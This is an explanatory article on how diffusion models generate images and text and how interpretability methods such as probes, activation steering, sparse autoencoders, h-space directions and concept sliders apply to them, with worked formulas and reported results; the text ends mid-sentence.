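# Interpretability and activation steering in diffusion-based generative models

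## How do diffusion models generate, and what do interpretability tools assume?

Diffusion models generate images, sound or text over many steps. They start from pure random noise or, for text, a row of blank positions, and a neural network removes a little of this corruption at each step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, turned it into a method that produced high-quality images. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux are diffusion models, and since 2025 several large language models have been too.

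Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and the lists of numbers these layers produce are called activations. Some tools read information from activations. In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs to change its output. Most of these tools were developed on autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from left to right. They depend on how those models run, and diffusion models run differently.

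### Adding noise and removing it

Training begins with a corruption process that involves no learning. Take a clean image x₀, which is just a long list of numbers, and mix it with random noise ε from a standard normal distribution:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t is the noise level, from 1 to a maximum T, and aₜ is a fixed constant that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. Ho and colleagues set T to 1,000 and increase bₜ, the noise added at each level, linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02; aₜ is the product of the factors (1 − b) up to level t. On that schedule, the weight of the image, √aₜ, is about 0.95 at level 100, 0.28 at level 500 and 0.006 at level 1,000, so an image at level 500 is already mostly noise.

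To train the network, Ho and colleagues picked an image, a random level t and a random ε, computed xₜ, and had the network predict ε from xₜ and t. The loss is the squared error, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², where ε̂ is the prediction. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, because xₜ is known and the mixing formula can be solved for x₀:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise at level T and applies the following update at every level down to 1:

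xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − bₜ / √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √(1 − bₜ) + σₜ · z

Each denoising step runs the network once, subtracts a small share of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z of fixed size σₜ (none at the last step). Papers usually number the noise levels downwards, so the early steps of generation have large t.

The formula for x̂₀ also gives researchers a guess at the final image at any step. When Ho and colleagues plotted these guesses, large-scale features appeared first and details last. They also fixed xₜ at various noise levels and finished the image several times with different random noise. Images that shared a very noisy xₜ had only large-scale features in common, while images that shared a nearly clean xₜ differed only in fine detail. The guesses are poor at the very start of generation because the formula divides by 0.006 at level 1,000, which multiplies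 any error in the predicted noise by more than 150.

### Guidance by a prompt

To make the image match a prompt or a class label c, developers feed c to the network as an extra input, so that the prediction becomes ε̂(xₜ, c). In practice this alone gives a rather loose match. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced c with an empty label at random, in 10, 20 or 50 per cent of cases, so that one network learned to predict both with and without the condition. (The two lower rates worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse.) During generation the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

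ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ)

If the model predicts 0.5 for one value with the prompt and 0.3 without it, a guidance weight of w = 3 gives 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. This is well past the conditional prediction, in the direction away from the unconditional one. Many papers instead report a scale s = 1 + w.

Guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. On 128 × 128 ImageNet images, with 256 sampling steps, Ho and Salimans measured a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better) of 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at guidance strength w = 0.3 and 21.53 at w = 4. Over the same range, the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence, rose from 82 to 421.

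The effect of an intervention on activations depends on whether researchers apply it in both passes. If it changes both predictions by the same amount d, the guided prediction changes by (1 + w)d − wd = d. If they intervene only in the pass with the prompt, the guided prediction changes by (1 + w)d, which is four times as much at w = 3. Real interventions will rarely shift both predictions equally, but the arithmetic is a reason to distrust comparisons of steering strength between papers that treat the two passes differently.

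### Two kinds of network

The equations don't specify the network's architecture. Until about 2022, nearly every image diffusion model used a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image representation in height and width while adding channels (numbers per position), and its second half expands the representation again. Skip connections carry intermediate results from the first half directly to the second, so part of the signal bypasses the middle. Later work calls the activations at the middle, over all denoising steps, h-space. In text-to-image U-Nets, the prompt enters through cross-attention, in which image positions receive information from the prompt's tokens.

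The network uses the same weights at every noise level, so it needs the level as an input. Ho and colleagues encoded the level, t, as a vector of sines and cosines, as transformers do for word positions. In the usual design, which *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises, a small fully connected network processes this vector and feeds the result into all layers of the U-Net.

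In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A separate autoencoder first compresses an image of 256 × 256 pixels, with 3 colour values each, into a grid of 32 × 32 positions with 4 values each. The diffusion transformer cuts this grid into patches, and patches of 2 × 2 positions give 256 tokens. The largest version represents each token with 1,152 numbers and passes the tokens through 28 blocks. A final linear layer turns each token into the predicted noise and its variance for that patch.

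Peebles and Xie tried four ways of telling this network the noise level and the class label. They appended both as extra tokens, added a cross-attention layer, or used one of two versions of adaptive layer normalisation. The version that won, adaLN-Zero, changes each block as follows:

n = (1 + s) · LayerNorm(h) + d

h_new = h + g · F(n)

LayerNorm standardises the token's vector h, and F is the attention or feed-forward operation. The scale s, the shift d and the gate g are vectors that a small network computes from the noise level and the label, and they are the same for every token in the image. The "Zero" refers to the start of training, when all gates are zero and every block passes its input through unchanged. After 400,000 training steps, this version's FID was nearly half that of the version with extra tokens, so the choice substantially affects image quality.

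The gate is the part of the block that matters most for interpretability. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that it scales what the block adds, dimension by dimension. If g were 0.1 for some dimension at an early step and 0.8 at a late one, the same output of F would add eight times as much to that dimension at the late step. Newer text-to-image transformers such as Flux also use joint attention, which runs over a single sequence of text and image tokens.

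### Masked diffusion for text

Adding small amounts of Gaussian noise works less naturally for words than for pixel values. Researchers first built text diffusion in continuous space, but most open models now corrupt text by masking, according to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025). At each level of corruption, a token either stays unchanged or becomes a special mask token, and masked tokens stay masked. The equivalent of pure noise is a text made up entirely of mask tokens.

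Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, a study of two such models, LLaDA and Dream, give the training objective. It draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, masks the text at that rate, and scores the model only on the masked positions:

loss = average of (1/t) · Σ −log p(correct token | masked text)

where the sum runs over the masked positions. Generation then proceeds in a loop:

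1. Place a fixed number of masks after the prompt.
2. Run the network once. It returns a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position.
3. Choose a token for each masked position.
4. Keep some of these choices and mask the rest again, so that the share of masks matches the next step of the schedule.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no mask remains.

A diffusion model that keeps two tokens per step generates an eight-token reply in four passes of the network, while an autoregressive model needs eight. Accuracy depends heavily on which tokens the sampler keeps. Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 school mathematics problems with 128 steps and one new token per step. The model solved 8 per cent of the problems when the sampler filled positions in random order, 56 per cent when it first filled the positions where the best candidate led the runner-up by the widest margin, and 59 per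 cent when it first filled the positions with the least spread-out probabilities.

In standard masked diffusion, the model cannot revise a token after filling it in. Yu and colleagues describe ways to allow revision, such as sampling rules that mask some filled positions again and corruption processes that also swap in random tokens.

Ho and colleagues observed that a diffusion process that masks coordinates one at a time in a fixed order, and learns to restore them one by one, is an autoregressive model. In practice, autoregressive models use causal attention, in which each position receives information only from the positions before it, while masked diffusion models use full attention, in which each position receives information from all the others.

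### The tools

The tools start from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every transformer layer adds its output. A researcher can therefore treat the vector h at a given layer as a sum of contributions. The working hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. This hypothesis has often been useful, but nobody has shown that it holds for everything a model represents.

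A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from the activation h. The researcher collects activations with known labels, for instance from true and false sentences, and fits a simple classifier, score = u · h + k, which predicts that the property is present when the score is positive. High accuracy on new examples means that h contains the information in a simple form. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe can succeed on a property that doesn't affect the output.

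A difference-of-means direction is cheaper still. It is the average activation over examples with a property minus the average over examples without it:

v = mean(h with property) − mean(h without property)

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v = (2, 0). Steering adds a multiple of such a direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

With h = (1, 2) and α = 1.5, the result is (4, 2). This is an intervention, so a change in the output is evidence that the direction influences behaviour. A large α can push activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, which degrades the output.

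Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels. They respond to a practical obstacle, which is that a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things, apparently because networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions. An SAE rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_E · h + b_E), ĥ = W_D · f + b_D

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

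The encoder W_E turns h into a long list f of feature strengths, with ReLU setting negative values to zero, and the decoder W_D uses f to compute ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which encourages the use of few features; λ sets the balance. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of about 16,000 features and a common variant, Top-K, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths. They measured how much of the activation the reconstruction captures and how much the model's own loss changes when ĥ replaces h in the running model. Each feature has a direction in the decoder that can serve as a steering vector.

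The output layer of a language model converts the model's final vector into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this same layer to the vector from an intermediate layer to show which words would score highest if the model stopped there.

Circuit analysis asks which components, such as attention heads or SAE features, produce a particular behaviour. In ablation the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input, and records the effect on a chosen measure m. For an autoregressive model m is usually the gap between the logits of a right and a wrong next word. Testing thousands of components one at a time is slow, so attribution methods estimate the effect from a gradient:

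effect ≈ (replacement − h) · ∂m/∂h

One backward pass gives the gradient for all components. The estimate is good when the replacement is close to h but can be badly off otherwise.

### What diffusion changes

An autoregressive model also takes its own output as input, but it computes the activations at each position once and can store them, because later words don't change earlier positions. A diffusion model recomputes every position at every step, using input that the previous step has changed. Researchers therefore have to specify the step as well as the layer when they refer to an activation, and steering needs a schedule over the steps.

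Wang and colleagues injected the same feature direction at each of 30 denoising steps. On Dream they added it at all positions, and on LLaDA only at the positions that were still masked. A hypothetical example has 30 positions, one new token per step, and a steering vector v of length 1 with α = 4. The unsteered activation at one masked position has a component of 1.00 along v at the first step, and that component grows by 0.05 per step as the surrounding text takes on the steered theme.

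| Step | Positions still masked | Component along v before injection | After injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 29 | 1.05 | 5.05 |
| 15 | 16 | 1.70 | 5.70 |
| 30 | 1 | 2.45 | 6.45 |

The network recomputes its activations at each step, so the 30 injections do not add up to 120. Their effect on the text does accumulate, because the text returns as input, and here this raises the component by 1.45. Steering all positions at all steps makes 30 × 30 = 900 additions, while steering only masked positions makes 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465. An autoregressive model that receives the vector once for each new token gets 30. The same α therefore gives rather different total amounts of steering in these settings. Stopping the steering early does not undo its effect, since whatever the model filled in at the first steps remains in the text.

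Activation statistics also change with the noise level. During generation, the network's input goes from almost pure noise to an almost clean image, or from all masks to nearly all words. In a diffusion transformer, the scale, shift and gate also change with the noise level. A probe or mean difference fitted at one step may therefore fail at another. The same α can also change the activations by a different proportion at each step. If the typical length of h were 20 at the first step and 40 at the last, adding a vector of length 4 would amount to 20 per cent of that length at the first step and 10 per cent at the last. The size of these shifts has to be measured for each model and layer. Common responses are to fit a separate direction for each step or to scale the injection to the size of the activations.

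Text diffusion models with full attention have no obvious position at which to read activations. In an autoregressive model, researchers often read the activation at the last token of the prompt, because only that position has received information from the whole prompt. With full attention, every position receives information from the whole sequence, including the masks and any text the model has already written further to the right. Wang and colleagues also had to choose which positions to use as training data for their SAEs, and trained one set on masked positions and another on unmasked ones. Full attention also makes causal reasoning harder, because a word near the end of a reply can influence a word near its beginning.

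Finally, image models have no vocabulary. The output layer of a diffusion transformer returns noise values for a patch, so applying it to an intermediate activation gives more noise values and no ranked list of words. A researcher can convert these values into a provisional picture with the formula for x̂₀, but a person or a second model then has to judge what the picture shows. In circuit analysis, the researcher has no next-word logit to use as the measure m and has to choose a substitute, such as a classifier's score on the finished image. Masked diffusion language models do have a vocabulary, so the logit lens still applies to them at every masked position and step.

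## Does the U-Net contain directions with a stable meaning?

Before diffusion models became standard, researchers used directions to steer generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN turns a random vector into an image in a single pass, and adding one fixed direction to that vector can make many different faces smile. This works less well with a diffusion model's starting noise, because changing the noise directly tends to distort the image or alter the wrong thing. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) shows that there are usable directions inside the network, in h-space, at the narrow middle of the U-Net. Editing images there doesn't require retraining the model.

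### Why a shift in the predicted noise cancels out

An obvious way to steer a diffusion model is to change the predicted noise ε̂ at every step. To show why this does little, Kwon and colleagues split the denoising update into two terms. They used DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise and can also run backwards, from a real photograph to the noise that would produce it:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · P(ε̂) + D(ε̂)

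D(ε̂) = √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

P is x̂₀, the guess at the finished image, which the sampler gets by subtracting the predicted noise from xₜ and rescaling. D puts back as much of the predicted noise as the next level requires. If a researcher adds a shift Δ to ε̂, the first term goes down and the second goes up:

change in xₜ₋₁ = (√(1 − aₜ − bₜ) − √(1 − aₜ)) / √(1 − bₜ) · Δ

The two square roots differ only by bₜ, the small amount of noise added at that level, which is about 0.01 at level 500 of the usual 1,000-level schedule. The image term then contributes −0.965Δ and the noise term +0.960Δ, which sum to −0.005Δ.

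The remedy is the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, which uses the shifted prediction ε̃ in the first term only:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · P(ε̃) + D(ε̂)

At level 500, the full −0.965Δ now reaches the image. This requires running the network twice at each step, because the sampler needs both predictions.

The cancellation argument covers only a single step, so it doesn't show that changing the predicted noise in both terms has little effect on the finished image. Classifier-free guidance also changes both terms, and its effect on images is large. The small remainders from each step add up when the shifts keep pointing the same way. If the network's predictions otherwise stayed the same, a constant Δ at every step from level 500 to the end would change the finished image by about 3.4 times Δ. In their demonstration, Kwon and colleagues used random noise as the shift, which would largely average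 out if drawn anew at each step.

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) later tested this in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. They changed h-space activations and let the change affect both terms. After they adjusted the strength, the edits looked very similar to those made with Asyrp. The asymmetric process therefore seems mainly to amplify the edits, and h-space directions don't depend on it.

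### The four claimed properties

In the face model that Haas and colleagues used, the middle layer holds 8 × 8 positions with 512 channels each, for an image of 256 × 256 pixels. No skip connection feeds into this layer. Kwon and colleagues also tried editing the other layers. Edits at the first six layers hardly changed the picture, edits at the two layers next to the middle one worked but needed delicate tuning, and edits at later layers produced severe artefacts.

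They trained a very small network that takes the activation h at a given step and returns an offset Δh to add to it. The training loss uses CLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in one shared space. It rewards a change in the image that points the same way as a change in text, such as from "face" to "smiling face", and a further term penalises other changes. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. For a smile, they applied the offset only from level 1,000 down to level 513, then added some fresh noise below level 167 to improve the picture. Edits that change more of the image need the offset for more steps, and turning a face into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait required it down to level 321.

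Kwon and colleagues claimed four properties for these offsets.

Homogeneity means that the same offset has the same effect on different images. An offset optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile when added to them. An offset optimised on the predicted noise instead distorted the other faces. Replacing the offsets with their average over 20 images gave almost identical results.

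Linearity means that scaling an offset scales the change, and that adding two offsets produces both changes. A negative multiple of the smile offset had the opposite effect, although training never included negative values.

Robustness means that images stay realistic when h is shifted. Adding random offsets as long as the smile offset changed the images only slightly and kept them realistic. Random offsets three times as long produced varied but still realistic images. Random shifts of the predicted noise severely distorted the images.

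Consistency across steps means that one offset, averaged over all the editing steps, works about as well as a separate offset for each step. This is the most useful of the four properties for interpretability, because the activations change with the noise level.

The evidence for all four consists mostly of example pictures. The one large human test measured which edits people preferred rather than any of the four. Eighty participants compared the h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the h-space edits overall in 95 per cent of cases for smiling and sad faces, 63 per cent for faces turned into Pixar characters or Neanderthals, and 77 per cent for churches. The margin was widest for smiling and sad faces, the attributes for which Kwon and colleagues had to train DiffusionCLIP themselves.

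Most of their edits also came from the small network, whose offset depends on the image. This is weaker evidence of stable meaning than a fixed direction would be, so the claim depends on the tests with averaged offsets. In these tests, the per-step offsets moved further from the overall average as denoising went on, and the average worked less well for attributes outside the training data. In a model trained on ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, the space was not divided by class. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange all had different representations, and finding a direction at all required first collecting similar images.

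### Directions from components and labels

Haas and colleagues looked for fixed directions without the small network. They used a diffusion model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They generated random faces, saved h at every step, and computed the components separately for each step. One editing direction, for example, is the second component at every step. Several of the leading directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length changed the image little, and at larger scales they quickly degraded it. The robustness that Kwon and colleagues reported therefore holds only up to a certain size of change to h.

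To find labelled directions, they used a classifier to score generated faces on 40 attributes. For each attribute, they computed the difference of means between the highest- and lowest-scoring faces, which gave one vector per step. A smile direction in h-space became stable after a few labelled examples, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200.

These directions often moved several attributes at once. If most people with glasses in the training data are old, a glasses direction will also contain some age. The remedy is to subtract the part of one direction that lies along the other:

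v₁′ = v₁ − (v₁ · v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

With a glasses direction v₁ = (3, 2) and an age direction v₂ = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Haas and colleagues measured the effect on 100 generated faces, repeated ten times, with CLIP scoring how much each of five attributes changed:

| Edit | Intended change, original direction | Largest side effect | Intended change, after subtraction | Largest side effect |
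|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

For three of the five original directions, the side effect was larger than the intended change. After subtraction, the intended attribute changed the most in every case, though only narrowly for glasses. Subtraction also weakened the age and gender edits. It can only remove attributes that someone has labeled.

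h-space doesn't hold the whole image either. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h activations of two generated faces and kept the noise fixed, gender and similar features changed places but the backgrounds stayed, since the skip connections carry information around the middle.

### Directions from the Jacobian

Finding directions from labels or principal components takes many images, but a Jacobian gives directions for a single image. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each of a function's outputs changes with each of its inputs. If the function is h = (3x₁, 0.5x₂), changing x₁ moves h six times as far as changing x₂ by the same amount, so x₁ is the dominant direction. For a larger table, the singular value decomposition finds the dominant directions and ranks them.

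Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, applied this to the encoder, the half of the U-Net that leads from the noisy image xₜ to h. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on xₜ and sum h over its positions, because the full Jacobian is too large to compute.
2. Find the small changes to xₜ that move h the most.
3. Add one of these changes to xₜ at a chosen step and rescale the result to avoid oversaturated colours.
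4. Continue denoising as usual and look at the picture to see what the direction does.

They tested it on models of celebrity faces and dog faces. At the first denoising step, the directions found for 100 images resembled one another far more than random directions would, so averaging similar ones gave directions that worked across images. Edits at that step changed hair colour and length, while edits halfway through changed make-up and wrinkles. Later in denoising, many weaker directions replaced the few dominant ones and shared directions became hard to define, so directions that are stable in this sense are mostly found in the early steps.

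One of their directions lengthened hair and also turned men into women, which they attributed to the training images containing few long-haired men. On Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with much broader training data, they found fewer directions, and some of these changed the image abruptly. Directions shared across images worked only for images generated from the same prompt.

Haas and colleagues computed a Jacobian for the other half of the network, from h to the predicted noise, to find the changes in h that alter the picture most. The resulting edits were more local, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows, and directions found on one face had similar effects on others. The two groups disagree about principal components, which Park and colleagues found to cause severe distortion or mix attributes. Both groups relied on example images, so the disagreement is hard to settle.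 When Haas and colleagues moved to models of churches and bedrooms, both their unsupervised methods gave less interpretable directions. Faces in the portrait datasets are aligned, with eyes and mouth always in about the same place, which probably makes directions easier to find and name.

### Training a set of directions without labels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained a set of K directions at once. Their system generates an image, picks a direction and a strength at random, and generates the image again from the same noise with that shift in h-space. A second network takes both images and predicts the direction and strength. Training the directions and this network together favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

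Directions that are easy to tell apart may still have no meaning. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the system learned to turn every digit into a fixed meaningless pattern, which made the guessing easy. A penalty on changed pixels didn't prevent this, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish shifted images from unshifted ones, and train the directions to fool it. This produced usable directions, but a person still had to look at the images to name each direction.

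### Directions from prompts

By 2025, interest had moved from editing faces to auditing text-to-image models, where naming hundreds of directions by hand is impractical. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) avoid this by using a prompt to define each vector. They run Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its larger successor SDXL on the prompt and record h. The raw activations were noisy and depended strongly on the step, even though trained offsets had been reported to be consistent across steps. Zeng and colleagues therefore attach a latent consistency model, an add-on that trains the network to predict the finished image in one step, and record h from that single prediction.

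To test for gender bias, they compare the vector for a neutral prompt such as "a doctor", h₀, with the vectors for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor":

score = d(h_female, h₀) − d(h_male, h₀)

Here d is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. A positive score means that the model's default doctor lies closer to the male one. As a check, they generated images from the neutral prompts and had CLIP classify the people in them. Five of their ten professions show the pattern:

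| Profession | Images classed as female, SD 1.5 | Score, SD 1.5 | Images classed as female, SDXL | Score, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58% | −0.0003 | 60% | 0.0107 |
| Chef | 12% | 0.0138 | 3% | 0.0185 |
| Doctor | 45% | 0.0170 | 23% | 0.0371 |
| Engineer | 2% | 0.0394 | 7% | 0.0428 |
| Pilot | 2% | 0.0470 | 0% | 0.0917 |

The broad trend is clear, but the score is only a rough guide to individual professions. Doctors score as more male than chefs in both models, yet both models generate female doctors far more often than female chefs. Teachers also score positive in SDXL, although most of the teachers it generates are women, so a score of zero doesn't indicate gender balance. The scores were fairly robust to rewording. Those based on "man" and "woman" correlated at 0.92 with the original scores, and those based on "Mr" and "Ms" at 0.72.

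This comparison goes further than pictures of successful edits, because it checks a number computed from activations against the images. It is still a correlation, and CLIP's errors affect it. The vectors also come from the model with the add-on and may not fully carry over to the ordinary model. For causal evidence, Zeng and colleagues added the difference between the vectors for "a portrait of a woman" and "a portrait of a man" to h while generating a king, a farmer and a scientist, and each became a woman. The difference vector worked across prompts, which Park and colleagues had not found on Stable Diffusion, but the evidence is again a few example images.

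They also used the method without a hypothesis. They recorded vectors for 24,700 captions of food photographs, grouped similar vectors automatically, and had a language model summarise each group. Most groups were unsurprising, such as soups or sandwiches, but two were based on plate shape, which few people would have tested for in advance. The dishes in one group had only a square plate in common, and the other group was of rectangular plates.

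### What people still do with h-space

Most of the 2022 and 2023 experiments used now outdated models that generate one kind of image and take no prompt. The technique survives as a component of editing methods. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) combines the h activations of two images to carry the content of one into the other. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space to guide generation towards an artist's style, and reports that the activations for different artists stay in separate clusters at four noise levels. Kwon and colleagues had listed style as a weakness, since their edits seldom changed more than the main object. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on Asyrp and keeps its division into editing, plain denoising and a final stage with fresh noise.

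For interpretability, h-space has also served as a place to train classifiers that reduce bias and, more recently, sparse autoencoders.

All of this work depends on the shape of the U-Net. The middle layer is a natural place to look because the network compresses the image there. A diffusion transformer keeps the same number of tokens, and the same number of values per token, in every block, so no layer stands out. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave transformers to future work. Their comparisons between prompts could in principle use vectors from any layer, but someone would first have to find a transformer layer where such vectors are equally stable.

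## How do concept sliders and transported activations steer an image model?

Two later methods steer image models without relying on the U-Net's middle layer. Concept sliders make a small trained change to the model's weights, and Activation Transport applies a simple function to the activations of many layers. Activation Transport is a more direct test of whether steering carries over from language models to image models, because the same method was used on both.

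### Training a slider

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, wanted a control that makes a generated person gradually older and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Rewriting the prompt from "person" to "old person" often changes the whole image. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W₀. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

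W = W₀ + α · B · A

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has a million weights. With a rank of 4, B has 1,000 × 4 entries and A has 4 × 1,000 entries, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. The factor α sets the strength of the change and later serves as the slider.

The training target comes from a statement about probabilities. For a prompt c, the new model should generate an image X with probability

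P*(X | c) ∝ P(X | c) · (P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X))^η

where c₊ is the attribute to strengthen ("old"), c₋ is its opposite ("young"), and η sets how far to go. Bayes' rule turns P(c₊ | X) into P(X | c₊) · P(c₊) / P(X). The same happens for c₋, and P(X) cancels. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to X removes the remaining constants. A diffusion model's predicted noise is this kind of gradient, up to a factor that is the same for every prompt, so the target becomes

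ε* = ε̂(xₜ, c) + η · (ε̂(xₜ, c₊) − ε̂(xₜ, c₋))

Suppose that for one value the model predicts 0.40 with "person", 0.55 with "old person" and 0.35 with "young person". With η = 2, the target is 0.40 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.80. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Start from random noise and denoise it partway, to level t, with the prompt c.
2. Run the original model on the result with c, c₊ and c₋, and compute ε*.
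3. Run the model with the slider, using only c, and adjust A and B to reduce the squared difference from ε*.

The arithmetic of a concept slider resembles that of classifier-free guidance. The slider stores the extrapolation in the weights, so it avoids the extra passes that guidance with additional prompts needs at every denoising step.

As with directions in h-space, an edit trained on a single pair of prompts often changes other attributes too, such as gender or race. Gandikota and colleagues therefore replace the difference with a sum over attributes p that should stay the same, such as a list of races:

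ε* = ε̂(xₜ, c) + η · Σₚ (ε̂(xₜ, c₊ and p) − ε̂(xₜ, c₋ and p))

Each term compares an old and a young person of the same race, which leaves age as the main difference that the terms share.

After training, a larger α strengthens the edit and a negative α reverses it. The slider stays off for the first denoising steps, when large-scale features form, to protect the layout. Turning it on at a noise level between 750 and 850, out of 1,000, gave the best balance between a strong edit and an intact image.

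### How well sliders isolate an attribute

Most of the experiments used the U-Net model SDXL. For each concept, Gandikota and colleagues generated 2,500 images and measured ΔCLIP and LPIPS. ΔCLIP is the increase in CLIP's score for how well the image matches a description of the edit. LPIPS is a perceptual distance from the original image, so a lower value means the edit preserved more of the original. One baseline, Prompt-to-Prompt, adds a word to the prompt and reuses the original image's cross-attention. The other, composition, combines the noise predictions for several prompts during generation.

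| Attribute | ΔCLIP: slider | Prompt-to-Prompt | Composition | LPIPS: slider | Prompt-to-Prompt | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Hair | 5.59 | 3.45 | 5.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 | 0.43 | 1.55 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Rusty | 7.60 | 7.67 | 6.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The sliders' clearest advantage is that they preserve more of the picture than composition, which changes the attribute nearly as much, or Prompt-to-Prompt, which makes objects equally rusty.

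Gandikota and colleagues also counted how often an age edit changed a person's apparent race or gender. The share was 0.10 with the slider, 0.33 with Prompt-to-Prompt and 0.38 with composition. Removing the list of attributes to preserve raised the slider's share to 0.36, similar to the baselines. Removing the low-rank limit instead raised the share to 0.19 and LPIPS from 0.06 to 0.23. Much of the separation between age and other attributes therefore comes from prompts that the researchers chose, so the slider's low share is weak evidence that the model itself separates them.

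Pairs of images can replace the prompts when a concept is hard to put into words. The slider then learns to produce one image of each pair at negative strength and the other at positive strength. An eye-size slider trained this way enlarged the eye area by 175 per cent, close to the 184 per cent in its training pairs. Two methods that teach the model a new concept from images enlarged it by 97 and 81 per cent.

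There is less evidence on how well sliders combine. Gandikota and colleagues stacked up to 50 sliders on one image, but showed only example pictures and didn't measure whether each slider kept its effect. Some sliders also work better in one direction than the other. Sliders for attributes with a natural opposite, such as cheap and expensive, were roughly symmetric, while a glasses slider had little left to remove at negative strength.

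Later users ran into similar limits. *VIBE* (2026), an image editor, used sliders on SDXL to produce training examples. The "tropical" slider performed poorly, so *VIBE* restricted it to scenes such as forests. It also required gender to stay the same and, for every slider except age, apparent age to change by at most three years. *CASL* (2026) trained sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a baseline for an interpretability method and tried strengths from 1 to 128. The scale of α evidently varies between set-ups.

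### Sliders for newer models

The training target for concept sliders does not depend on a U-Net. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes a transformer version that adapts only the matrices in the attention layers. The method *FreeSliders* proposes needs no training and works on images, audio and video. *Text Slider* (2025) also extends LoRA sliders to video.

Flux models predict a velocity, the direction of travel between noise and image, instead of the noise. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies the slider idea to this velocity. It trains a small LoRA for switching the lights in a scene, runs the model at strengths +s and −s, and extracts a direction whose sign determines whether the lights are on or off. Kontinuous Kontext, which *FlowSlider* (2026) summarises, instead trains a small network that converts a strength value into offsets for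 the transformer's modulation, the mechanism through which the noise level enters each block.

*Measured Sliders* (2026) defines a slider using measurements on the finished image and names the quantities that must stay fixed. It also discusses SliderSpace, which finds several LoRA directions from the variety of images that one prompt produces. In October 2026, *SliderEdit++* still listed smoothness, consistency and independence between controls as weaknesses of existing sliders.

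### Weight edits, activation edits and explanations

A slider changes weights, but it has much in common with activation steering. For an input h, the edited layer returns

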